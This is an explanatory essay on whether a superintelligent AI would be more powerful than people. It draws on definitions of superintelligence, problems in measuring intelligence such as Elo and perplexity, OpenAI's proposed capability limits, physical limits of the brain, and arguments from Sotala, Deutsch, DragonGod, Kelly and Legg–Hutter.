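# Whether superintelligent AI would be more powerful than people, and how to reason about abilities never yet observed

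## What would it mean for an AI to be no more powerful than a typical human?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, not just in one field such as chess. Nobody has built one. The idea dates from the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it in a 2014 book. By 2026 companies were planning for it. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wanted to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the workday to prepare for superintelligence.

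People who take the prospect of superintelligent AI seriously disagree about how powerful it would be compared with humans. Some expect AI to level off at roughly human ability. Others expect very intelligent machines that change less than their intelligence would suggest, because they still have to wait for experiments, permits and deliveries. Still others expect a gap between AI and people like the one between people and chimpanzees. These groups often misunderstand one another, partly because "powerful", "intelligent" and "human" can each mean several things.

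### Intelligence, capability and power

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Capability, a narrower notion, is how well a system does one particular task, such as translating a contract or finding a fault in a program. Power is how far an agent can achieve its goals in the world, given its resources and the opposition it meets.

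Suppose an epidemiologist works out before anyone else that one well is spreading cholera through a town. She has no authority to close the well, but the mayor does, even though he could not have done her analysis and does not understand it. At that point she is more capable than the mayor but less powerful. Within a month, she may persuade him or the voters, or take a post that lets her close wells herself. Intelligence often leads to power in ways like these, but how reliably it does so is an empirical question that defining the terms can't settle.

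### What the word "superintelligence" already implies

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligent AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", so it must far surpass even the cleverest person alive in each activity. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

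Bostrom (2014), quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". He also used the term "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly more intelligent than all of contemporary humanity combined.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It also sets the most demanding concrete test for artificial superintelligence. Such a system must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It must do so on virtually any problem, and perhaps ten times faster. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo,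 which plays the board game Go, fail the test because each is superhuman in only one domain.

On all of these definitions, "a superintelligence no cleverer than a person" is a contradiction, like a giant of average height. If the best AI that anyone can build is no cleverer than a person, then nobody has built a superintelligence. Someone who doubts superintelligence must therefore doubt either that it will ever exist or that it would matter much if it did. The definitions don't show that superintelligence is possible, since a word can have a clear meaning and apply to nothing. They also don't mention power, so a superintelligence with no more power than a person is not a contradiction. It may be unlikely, but showing that would require a separate argument.

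### Three claims that do make sense

If AI ability levelled off near the human level, superintelligence would never arrive. Genewein and colleagues think such a plateau is unlikely, at least when groups of AI systems working together are counted. They expect the level AI reaches to depend on diminishing returns or on hard limits to the supply of computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord also expects AI to hit some ceiling, and his *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several candidates: the limits of intelligence itself, energy and matter, silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data, and whatever AI the process of improvement starts from. Most of these have no evident connection with human beings. Training data is the most likely exception, since so much of it comes from people. Anyone who expects the ceiling to be at the human level in particular needs a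 reason for placing it there.

A different claim is that AI could far exceed people in intelligence but gain little power from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that a long causal chain separates an increase in AI capability from its effect on society, and that the benefits and risks arrive only when somebody deploys the system. Believers in superintelligence concede part of this. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that nobody can be sure it would cure ageing or restore the climate. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, and could still lose a game that it started at a disadvantage. But an agent far from omnipotent could still be much more powerful than any person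 or government, so most of the disagreement remains.

The remaining claim is that one AI system is worth about one person. People are easy to count because each has one body and one working day. But a program can run in many copies at once, and the copies can share everything that any of them has learned. Good (1962) remarked that if machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Genewein and colleagues accept this and allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. We therefore can't say whether one AI is worth one person without first defining what counts as one AI.

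These claims are independent, and people who hold one often borrow support from another without noticing. Neither levelling off nor weak returns to intelligence is enough to show that AI will be no more powerful than a typical human. A million copies of an AI of ordinary ability might do the work of a large organisation, which has much more power than a typical human. To reach the conclusion, either claim must be combined with the one-for-one count.

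### Compared with whom?

"Human level" can mean the level of a typical person, the best specialist in a field, or a large organisation. Good and Goldman both use the best specialist as their standard. Goldman describes superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. Genewein and colleagues compare human-level AI to a typical person, and superintelligence to something the size of a whole research field.

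Whether an AI counts as more powerful than humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. Imagine an AI that does every cognitive task about as well as a good professional in that field, drafting a will like a competent solicitor and reading a scan like a competent radiologist. It would far outperform a typical person in nearly every field, because a typical person has no training in most of them. The best specialists would outperform it in their own fields, but none could match its range. A large hospital or engineering firm already employs good professionals of every kind it needs and can put two hundred of them on a job. It could therefore do more work than a single copy of the AI, though it might not do more than ten thousand copies. Genewein and colleagues place roughly this kind of machine, which matches experts in every field but doesn't surpass them, between human-level AI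 and superintelligence.

The human level also rises as technology improves, since someone with a library, a search engine and an AI assistant outperforms the same person without them. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. They also considered defining a superintelligence as a system that does no better with a large group of people helping than it does alone. They rejected that definition because it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, and could mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete. People would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

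The typical person is the lowest of these standards, and AI already exceeds it on many tasks. Genewein and colleagues list feats by AI systems up to 2026, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantage of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A typical person could not begin to do either. Anyone who says in late 2026 that AI is about as able as a typical human must therefore mean some kind of average over many tasks.

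### Uneven abilities

A person who is good at algebra is usually at least passable at arithmetic and at following a story. People are so used to abilities occurring together that they infer one from another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "familiar intelligence" and argue that AI has "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others. The mixture can occur within a single domain, where AI may produce a real insight alongside an error that few people would make. In February 2026, they wrote that reliably interpreting everyday visual scenes and performing feats of manual dexterity were still hard for AI, though easy for people.

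Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither a bizarre mistake nor an above-average IQ score, which language models can already get, shows how intelligent a system is overall. Their best illustration is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees a change, and the program will then mislabel it. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggest that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that human eyes do not pick up, whereas critics took such errors as proof that the programs had understood nothing. Optical illusions fool people in a similar way, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

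They go further and deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to reduce such a profile to one number. Suppose an AI scores 9 for proving theorems and 2 for making sense of a crowded street, while a person scores 5 for each. If the two tasks count equally, the AI wins by 5.5 to 5. If the street scene gets three quarters of the weight, the person wins by 5 to 3.75. Neither weighting is the correct one, and with thousands of tasks there are far more weightings to choose from.

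Some comparisons of ability are not arbitrary. When one profile is higher than another on every task, every weighting of the tasks gives the same ranking. Bostrom's definition and that of Genewein and colleagues require something close to this, superiority in virtually all domains, so they still work even though intelligence is not a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can still fairly dispute whether such a machine is likely. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain, and they would abandon the idea of a progression from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence.

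An AI that is worse than people at some things might still be far ahead in the abilities that matter most for power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably be fatal to humanity, argue this in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*. They agree that intelligence is not one number, and that more of it may not always bring more power. But animal intelligence is not one number either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Bats use sonar better than any person does, but this has not given them power over people. The comparison shows that an AI with uneven abilities could still be far ahead of people, but it is not by itself a reason to expect that.

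### Why "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning

We can say that one parcel is twice as heavy as another because kilograms have equal units and a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10. Intelligence is even harder to measure than temperature. Ord points out that researchers don't agree on what to measure: some mean success across many tasks, while the computer scientist François Chollet means how efficiently a system learns new tasks from a given amount of data and computation. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would show only their order, not the distances between them.

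He takes his example from games. In the standard model of playing strength, each player has a strength *s*, and the odds that player A beats player B are the ratio of their strengths:

odds = *s*(A) / *s*(B)

A chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted by some constants for historical reasons. In the usual version, the difference between two ratings is 400 × log₁₀ of the odds, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1.

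Now suppose that a program gains 100 Elo points every year, and that each new version plays against the original.

| Year | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the original | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds, which grow tenfold every four years. Ord objects that people report the linear measure for chess and then contrast it with exponential progress elsewhere, when the difference may lie only in the units. In the last column, the program's share of games won rises by 41 percentage points in the first four years, 8 in the next four and less than 1 in the four after that. A reader who saw only this column would conclude that progress had levelled off, but it describes the same games as the other columns and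 flattens because a share cannot exceed 100%.

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, so scores cannot exceed 100%. If scores level off, AI may have stopped improving, or the test may just have no harder questions. A measure can also exaggerate progress. Ord considers the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake, which would become infinite if the system became perfectly reliable, even though its accuracy had only reached 100% on one kind of task.

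Changing the scale does not change the order of the systems. Ord also shows that if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Whether there is an explosion in that strict sense therefore doesn't depend on which of the two scales is used, although the shape of the curve before that date does. For most purposes it is safer to set the curves aside and ask which tasks a system can do, how fast and at what cost, and which people or organisations can still do them better.

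### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

The difficulty of measuring AI against people became a practical problem on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI proposed that AI developers limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argues that these limits should evolve over time. It also proposes a series of capability thresholds, which a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. In a post the same day, reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", which he called "a very deep question".

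The proposal assumes two of the claims above, that AI would not stop near the human level on its own and that intelligence brings power. It is less clear about the standard of comparison, since "people" could mean typical people, experts or institutions. Altman said the limits could rise as human capabilities grow, so his baseline changes with technology, whereas Genewein and colleagues fix theirs at 2010.

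OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, used together with other evaluations, and called it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Eight days earlier, its chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so the quality of the predictions is the thing to track. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 0 for a perfect predictor. On its main test set, this figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to below 0.8 for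 its recent models.

Pachocki openly acknowledged the score's weaknesses, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes him at length. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses the large gains that come from letting a model reason at length before it answers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although almost three years of progress separate them. He still thinks the measure is useful, mainly for following one company's models over time (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Language is partly unpredictable, so the score has a floor somewhere above zero, and nobody knows where. Pachocki expects that near the floor the score will hardly move, while each small gain will correspond to a larger leap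 in intelligence, as in the last column of the chess table.

Perplexity ranks models against one another, so setting a limit relative to people would require someone to connect the scores to what a typical person, a specialist or a company can do. OpenAI's statement gives no number for the limit, and according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki had not named a number or a date either. So far, people have learned which abilities go with a score only after a model has reached it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began to arrive after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing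 for them.

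## Is the human brain close to the limit of what a mind can do?

AI might level off near the human level if the brain is already about as good as a mind can get. Engineers might then copy the brain or make it cheaper, but they could never improve on it much.

AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, argues instead that minds better than ours are very likely to be physically possible. Brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible. Nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit, and machines are free of several constraints that shaped brains. The group also argues that engineers can probably build such minds, and that somebody probably will because they would be worth a great deal of money. Its conclusion concerns "superhuman AI", which it defines as a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially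 surpass them at some, a lower bar than superintelligence.

### From brains to machines that people can build

No single brain can do every job as well as the best person at it, so the existence of brains proves slightly less than it seems to. If a brain has room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could do any career might need far more storage and cost far more to run. AI Impacts therefore uses all human brains together as its example, because humanity does perform every human task at the level of the best person, and each extra task requires only one person's labour. The worry about storage has also faded since 2022, because AI systems can already memorise large parts of the internet, as Genewein and colleagues note.

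AI Impacts' main argument that human brains are not near the limit is that nobody has given a reason to think they are, so the claim rests partly on ignorance. AI Impacts concedes that people do reach the limit on some tasks. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nobody could get much more value out of choosing lunch from a menu. But Go can be played better than people play it, and even a task that people do perfectly might still be done faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts had not seen a careful count of how many tasks have room for improvement, so the premise is weaker support for large improvements on nearly all tasks than for some improvement on some of them.

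Showing that something is physically possible doesn't show that people can make it. The water in Niagara Falls was in some exact arrangement ten minutes ago, but people may never be able to recreate it. They have no usable description of where all the water was, and even if they had one, tiny errors in following it would soon grow into large ones. AI Impacts thinks that neither obstacle applies to minds, though the first did hold up AI research for decades, because nobody could write down how to recognise a face or follow a story. Researchers got round it by specifying a learning procedure and letting the system find the details. Growing errors matter less for minds because many different brains can think, as billions of people show, whereas only one arrangement of water would match the original.

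AI Impacts adds that human-level performance was unlikely to require completely different methods, because existing AI already did many human-like tasks at some level. This argument offered modest support in 2022, but it is much stronger now that AI systems have proved open mathematical conjectures and rewritten very large programs. AI already surpasses people substantially at some tasks. It is still in doubt whether it can do so at "virtually all" of them, as AI Impacts' definition requires.

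### What the physical figures show

AI Impacts takes its figures for speed and size from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's summary of Bostrom's book. The table also compares the power consumption of a brain with the gigawatt scale of AI infrastructure that Genewein and colleagues mention.

| | Human brain | Machine | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion times a second | About 10 million times |
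| Signal speed | Hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second | About a million times |
| Power | About 20 watts | About a gigawatt | About 50 million times |
| Size | Must fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse | No fixed ratio |

None of these ratios measures quality of thought. Even the chip in a cheap calculator switches far faster than a neuron. The ten-million-fold ratio isn't a ratio of thinking speeds either, because a processor does something very simple in each cycle, while the brain has 86 billion neurons working at once. If a neuron fires 200 times a second and a person recognises a face in half a second, there is time for only about 100 firings one after another, so the brain must be doing a vast amount of work in parallel. The gigawatt figure measures the power available, and the brain may well get more thought out of each watt.

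The figures show that physics would allow a machine to run a program as good as the brain's much faster and on a much larger scale. They don't show whether anyone can write or train such a program. Some of the brain's constraints may even have improved human thought. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people had to form compact models of the world and of one another because they take in and give out information slowly. A machine that can take in whole libraries may never need such models. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to give AI at least some human abstractions, though they are not sure that this is enough.

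Some biologists think brains are near a physical limit. The science writer Douglas Fox collects their evidence in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. A bigger brain needs longer connections, which delay signals. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but already uses 20% of the body's energy at rest.

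Making the parts smaller doesn't help for long either. Neurons fire when protein gates in their membranes open, and heat alone can open one at random. A fibre needs many gates so that one random opening doesn't set off a signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that fibres become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred.

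The trade-off between noise, size and energy in neurons is the best physical evidence that human brains have little room to improve, but it concerns brains made of neurons. Engineers face a similar trade-off when they shrink transistors, but they can switch to a new design, whereas evolution has to modify what already exists. Laughlin himself expects diminishing returns from better brains, rather than a hard limit like the speed of light.

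The human level would be the ceiling for machines too only if extra intelligence stopped helping at the same point where neurons, calories and the width of the birth canal happened to limit our brains. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), sees no obvious reason for that coincidence. He allows that returns may have been diminishing all along, but slowly enough for evolution to keep favoring more intelligence. In that case the human level would not be a special point, but improvements beyond it might take a lot of resources.

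### How much better than an expert could a machine be?

Hardware comparisons leave out what a better mind would do differently. Sotala addresses this using research on human experts, whose skill he divides into recognising patterns and running mental simulations.

Sotala illustrates pattern recognition with a story from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed into a basement fire he hadn't known about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In Sotala's account, he had learned what kitchen fires are like and noticed that this one didn't fit. Given more time, he might have worked out that the fire was underneath him, which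 would have been mental simulation.

Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six steps. In one of his examples, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts could name only the first two, ran no simulation and mostly followed their ideology. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government's promise to be ruthless in closing unproductive plants. Adding the government's caution as a fourth factor might have improved the forecast considerably.

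Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so Sotala expects that AI could run much larger simulations than people can. But he points out that human working memory differs from computer memory, and that adding chips alone would not enlarge it. It may depend on how well a person separates relevant from irrelevant information. A machine that could hold ten thousand factors in memory would still have to identify the relevant ones.

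Better pattern recognition could also make some subjects more predictable than they now seem. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists learned what to look for. Sotala suggests that the behaviour of individual people might become more predictable in the same way, and cites a 2015 study in which a program judged personality from Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than people's friends did. He accepts that chaotic systems limit prediction, but sees no reason to think that human predictions are close to those limits.

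Sotala also asks whether greater ability stops improving people's achievements at the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people over several decades. Among participants in the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter, and 3% won tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4%. This is evidence against a plateau within the human range, but weaker evidence about abilities beyond it. The tenure figures may also exaggerate the effect of ability, because a small advantage can decide who gets a job when few are available.

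Sotala argues that a fast learner could get much of its feedback from records instead of waiting for events in the world. Chess players spend more time guessing grandmasters' moves in published games, and checking their guesses, than playing matches. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, computer code or proofs, though a subject such as physics would probably require new experiments.

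Sotala concludes that no AI could make one plan that covered every contingency, but that an AI could adapt to events better and faster than people. He argues only that this is plausible, because he finds room for improvement in each part of expertise without measuring how much the improvements would add up to. Later results fit one of his guesses, that programs which know the valid steps of a proof might become superhuman mathematicians if they gained a learned sense of which steps were worth taking. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up in finite time.

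### The comparison with chimpanzees

People who expect a large gap between AI and humans often compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and contains the same kinds of parts. Yet people have built cities and visited the Moon, while chimpanzees' survival depends largely on what people allow. If a modest difference between brains can matter this much, the difference between a brain and a much larger machine might matter even more.

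Sotala reports two inferences that Yudkowsky drew from the comparison in 2013. The first is that brains must have needed better organisation as well as greater size, because evolution can enlarge a brain quickly and would otherwise have taken much less time to get from chimpanzee-like ancestors to people. The second is that steady gains in ability do not always require exponentially more hardware, because the difference in brain size is only fourfold. If both inferences are right, a fairly small improvement in an AI's design could have large effects.

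But brains may explain less of the gap than they seem to. A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, argues that much of it comes from knowledge accumulated over many generations. A human raised by chimpanzees would have little influence over the world. History supports this. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) notes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that people capable of thought lived through hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas. Their brains were much like ours, but their traditions limited their power over nature.

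If Deutsch is right, we can't use the chimpanzee comparison to judge how much power a slightly better brain brings by itself. But this doesn't support the view that AI will stop at the human level, because AI is unusually good at absorbing accumulated knowledge. The same contributor says that no person could read even a fraction of the text used to train a language model.

An evolutionary argument from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, suggests that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to build civilisation. Human mental abilities have hardly changed in 20,000 years, so people built civilisation almost as soon, by evolutionary standards, as they were able to. In this respect they are like the first amphibian to crawl onto a beach, which was far from the best possible land animal. Deutsch's long stasis casts doubt on the timing, since people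 may have had the ability long before they used it. But he also holds that the human brain evolved to preserve culture, and that the benefits of innovation played little or no part. On his account too, it would be surprising if evolution had produced the best possible brain for science.

### Have people already crossed the last threshold?

The evolutionary argument was a reply to *Why do people think humans are stupid?*, a LessWrong post by DragonGod. DragonGod accepts that the gap between people and chimpanzees is enormous but denies that there could be another like it. He or she argues that evolution produced a "universal learner", which can learn anything any mind can learn, somewhere between honeybees and humans. People can use paper and computers to deal with ideas too big to hold in their heads. On this view, a superintelligence would be like a very clever person with a faster mind,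 a larger memory and a longer attention span.

The argument is an analogy with the theory of computation. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't do some simple jobs, such as checking that every opening bracket in a text of any length has a closing one, because a long enough text will exhaust its memory. A Turing machine, which can write on an endless tape, can do this and everything else that any known kind of computer can do, though some computers are faster. DragonGod thinks that minds are similar, and that no further jump in kind is possible once a mind is universal.

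Deutsch reaches the same conclusion by arguing that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other. He infers that human brains can think anything an AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can remove those differences. He adds that new knowledge always comes from guessing and criticising guesses, so he doesn't expect machines to have a better method than people.

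However, a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Suppose an AI needs a trillion arithmetic steps to find an answer. A person who knew the program could do the same steps with a pencil. At one step a second, without sleep, this would take about 32,000 years. The person would then have the answer but might have no idea why it was right. The theory of computation guarantees only that people could follow the steps. Deutsch needs a stronger guarantee, because he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create understanding.

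DragonGod sees part of this difficulty, noting that an ant's nervous system may also be a universal computer, yet nobody can teach an ant what a Turing machine is. DragonGod answers that the ant has universal hardware but lacks the universal learning software that humans have. That may be true, but it is a claim about human learning, and theorems about computers cannot prove it.

Some people argue that the human brain is close to the limit because a sufficiently motivated and well-equipped person seems able to grasp anything, given enough time. One commenter asks how a person would notice an exception, since you can't tell that an idea is missing if it is beyond both your language and your imagination. Another asks whether a chimpanzee, comparing itself with an ant shortly before humans arrived, could have made the same argument. DragonGod found this comparison emotionally powerful but unconvincing.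 It isn't a proof, because we might be right even though the chimpanzee would have been wrong, but it does show that being impressed by our own abilities is poor evidence that we are near the limit.

A further objection, raised by a commenter, is to ask whether someone becomes a universal learner at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. A sharp threshold should fall at some IQ, but if the threshold is blurred, there may be room above the cleverest humans. DragonGod could reply that nearly everyone is above the threshold and that slower learners just need more time. The commenter doubts that every person would invent quantum physics if given eternal youth and a laptop. Nobody can run that experiment, so the objection doesn't settle whether humans are universal learners, but it makes universality look less like an all-or-nothing trait.

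### When a difference of degree is large enough

Even if DragonGod and Deutsch are right that machines will never have an idea people couldn't eventually understand, people might never reach a new idea before a much faster machine does. If a machine does the same thinking as a person 1,000 times faster, a problem that takes it a month would take the person 83 years, though several people could pass the work on from one to the next. If the machine were a million times faster, the problem would take people 83,000 years, which is longer than civilisation has lasted.

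Memory works similarly. A person can list forty causes of a financial crisis in a notebook, but still has to think about their interactions a few at a time, as Klein's experts did. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, one participant argues that finite memory limits the theories people can entertain, and that this is "effectively a qualitative limit". AIs would also have a limit, though perhaps a higher one. Another participant answers that people can always create more memory when they need it. That is true of storage, but much less obviously true of how much a mind can consider at once.

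Deutsch would say that people can close this gap too, since any technology that speeds up AI can also speed up human thought. Perhaps it will, but a person whose brain has been extended by machines until it matches an AI is very different from a typical human today, and the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that such extensions will arrive as soon as the AI does. His argument about what people could become therefore doesn't show that people as they are will keep up.

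DragonGod concedes that a machine able to follow many lines of thought at once might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human scientists centuries. DragonGod calls that difference "qualitatively huge", though still smaller than the one between chimpanzees and people. The remaining doubt is how much extra speed helps. If each move in a plan offers ten options, a machine that checks every possibility needs 1,000 times as much computing power to look three moves further ahead. Genewein and colleagues agree that such brute force fails on nearly all serious problems. They add that AI has made its breakthroughs by searching more cleverly, so the computing power needed to check everything is a poor guide to what a machine that searches well can achieve.

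For most practical purposes, we do not need to settle whether AI would differ from people in kind or only in degree. A commenter on DragonGod's post also thinks it is fair to ask whether a machine could think a thought that no human could understand in a billion years, but that the answer matters little for how dangerous AI would be.

### Kevin Kelly's objection

All these comparisons assume that one mind can be more intelligent than another. The technology writer Kevin Kelly disputes this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things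 but none better at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more recent version of this objection. The answer to both versions is that a mind ahead on every dimension is ahead however the dimensions are weighted.

Kelly argues that no superintelligent mind will exist, because engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each job worse than a machine specialised for it. This is true when the machines have equal resources. But a large hospital can be better than a village doctor at both surgery and paediatrics because it has more of everything, and an AI in a warehouse can use much more power than a brain, which runs on 20 watts. The AI could also contain specialised parts, or use other programs when it needed them. To be superintelligent, it only has to outperform people, not every specialised machine.

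Kelly also points out that no known physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence probably isn't either, and he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" If intelligence has many dimensions, each with its own limit, people would be at the maximum only if they had reached every limit. His own examples show that we have not. Squirrels are better than us at remembering where things are, and Kelly says that calculators are better at arithmetic and search engines at memorising text. We could be near the limit on other dimensions, but each would need its own evidence.

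Kelly's remarks on computing also bear on Deutsch's argument, although he aims them at believers in superhuman AI. He says that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has, so two very different machines won't be equivalent in real time. Kelly infers that silicon minds won't think much like people. By the same reasoning, people with notebooks won't be equivalent to silicon minds. A machine also doesn't have to resemble a person to outperform one. Kelly observes that aeroplanes fly with fixed wings and propellers, as no animal does. They also carry far heavier loads than any bird, though birds can land in many places where aeroplanes can't.

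### The highest possible score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists, proposed a way to turn many abilities into one number in 2007. Their measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a stock market, including every goal that a program could score. An agent's intelligence is its average success across all of them, with simpler environments counting for more:

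intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and so weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in them scores 0.59. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each scores 0.53. The specialist scores higher because it earns more in the simplest environment, which has the most weight. The greatest possible score is 0.875, for an agent that earns 1 in all three. The real measure has infinitely many environments, but its greatest possible score is also finite, so on this definition Kelly is right that intelligence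 can't increase forever.

The formula doesn't fully answer his objection, since its weights also depend on a choice of programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program. Theorists often set this aside because a fixed-size translator can convert one language into another, but Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice. They also note the criticism that an average over every computable world may not measure what matters in ours.

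Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI earns the highest average reward any agent can across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, though other agents can beat it in particular environments. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world and giving simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the descriptions that predicted what it observed and lowers the others. It then chooses the action with the most long-run reward, averaged over the descriptions that remain. AIXI explores without being told to, because finding out which environment it is in helps it earn more reward later.

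Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that fits a set of observations requires determining which programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Researchers can approximate AIXI, but doing so takes a prohibitive amount of computation. For example, there are about 10³⁰ possible programs 100 bits long, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all.

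AIXI therefore shows that the human level has no special place in the definition of intelligence, and that people are below the theoretical maximum. It doesn't show how far below the maximum the best buildable machine would be. The Legg–Hutter measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, but every step a real machine computes takes time and energy. AIXI's score would be the same whether the best machine anyone could build were slightly cleverer than a typical human or vastly cleverer than all of humanity.

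Genewein and colleagues try to connect the theory to present AI. Training a large model to predict text from across the internet can count as a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, and one that improves with scale. They see this as some reason to think current methods could lead to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. They say the argument is incomplete and inconclusive, and that serious shortcomings in those methods might soon become apparent.

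## Does AI progress stop at the level of the people it learns from?

Even if minds much better than ours are possible, AI might never become one. Today's systems learn mostly from people, and a system that only copies people has no obvious way to surpass them.

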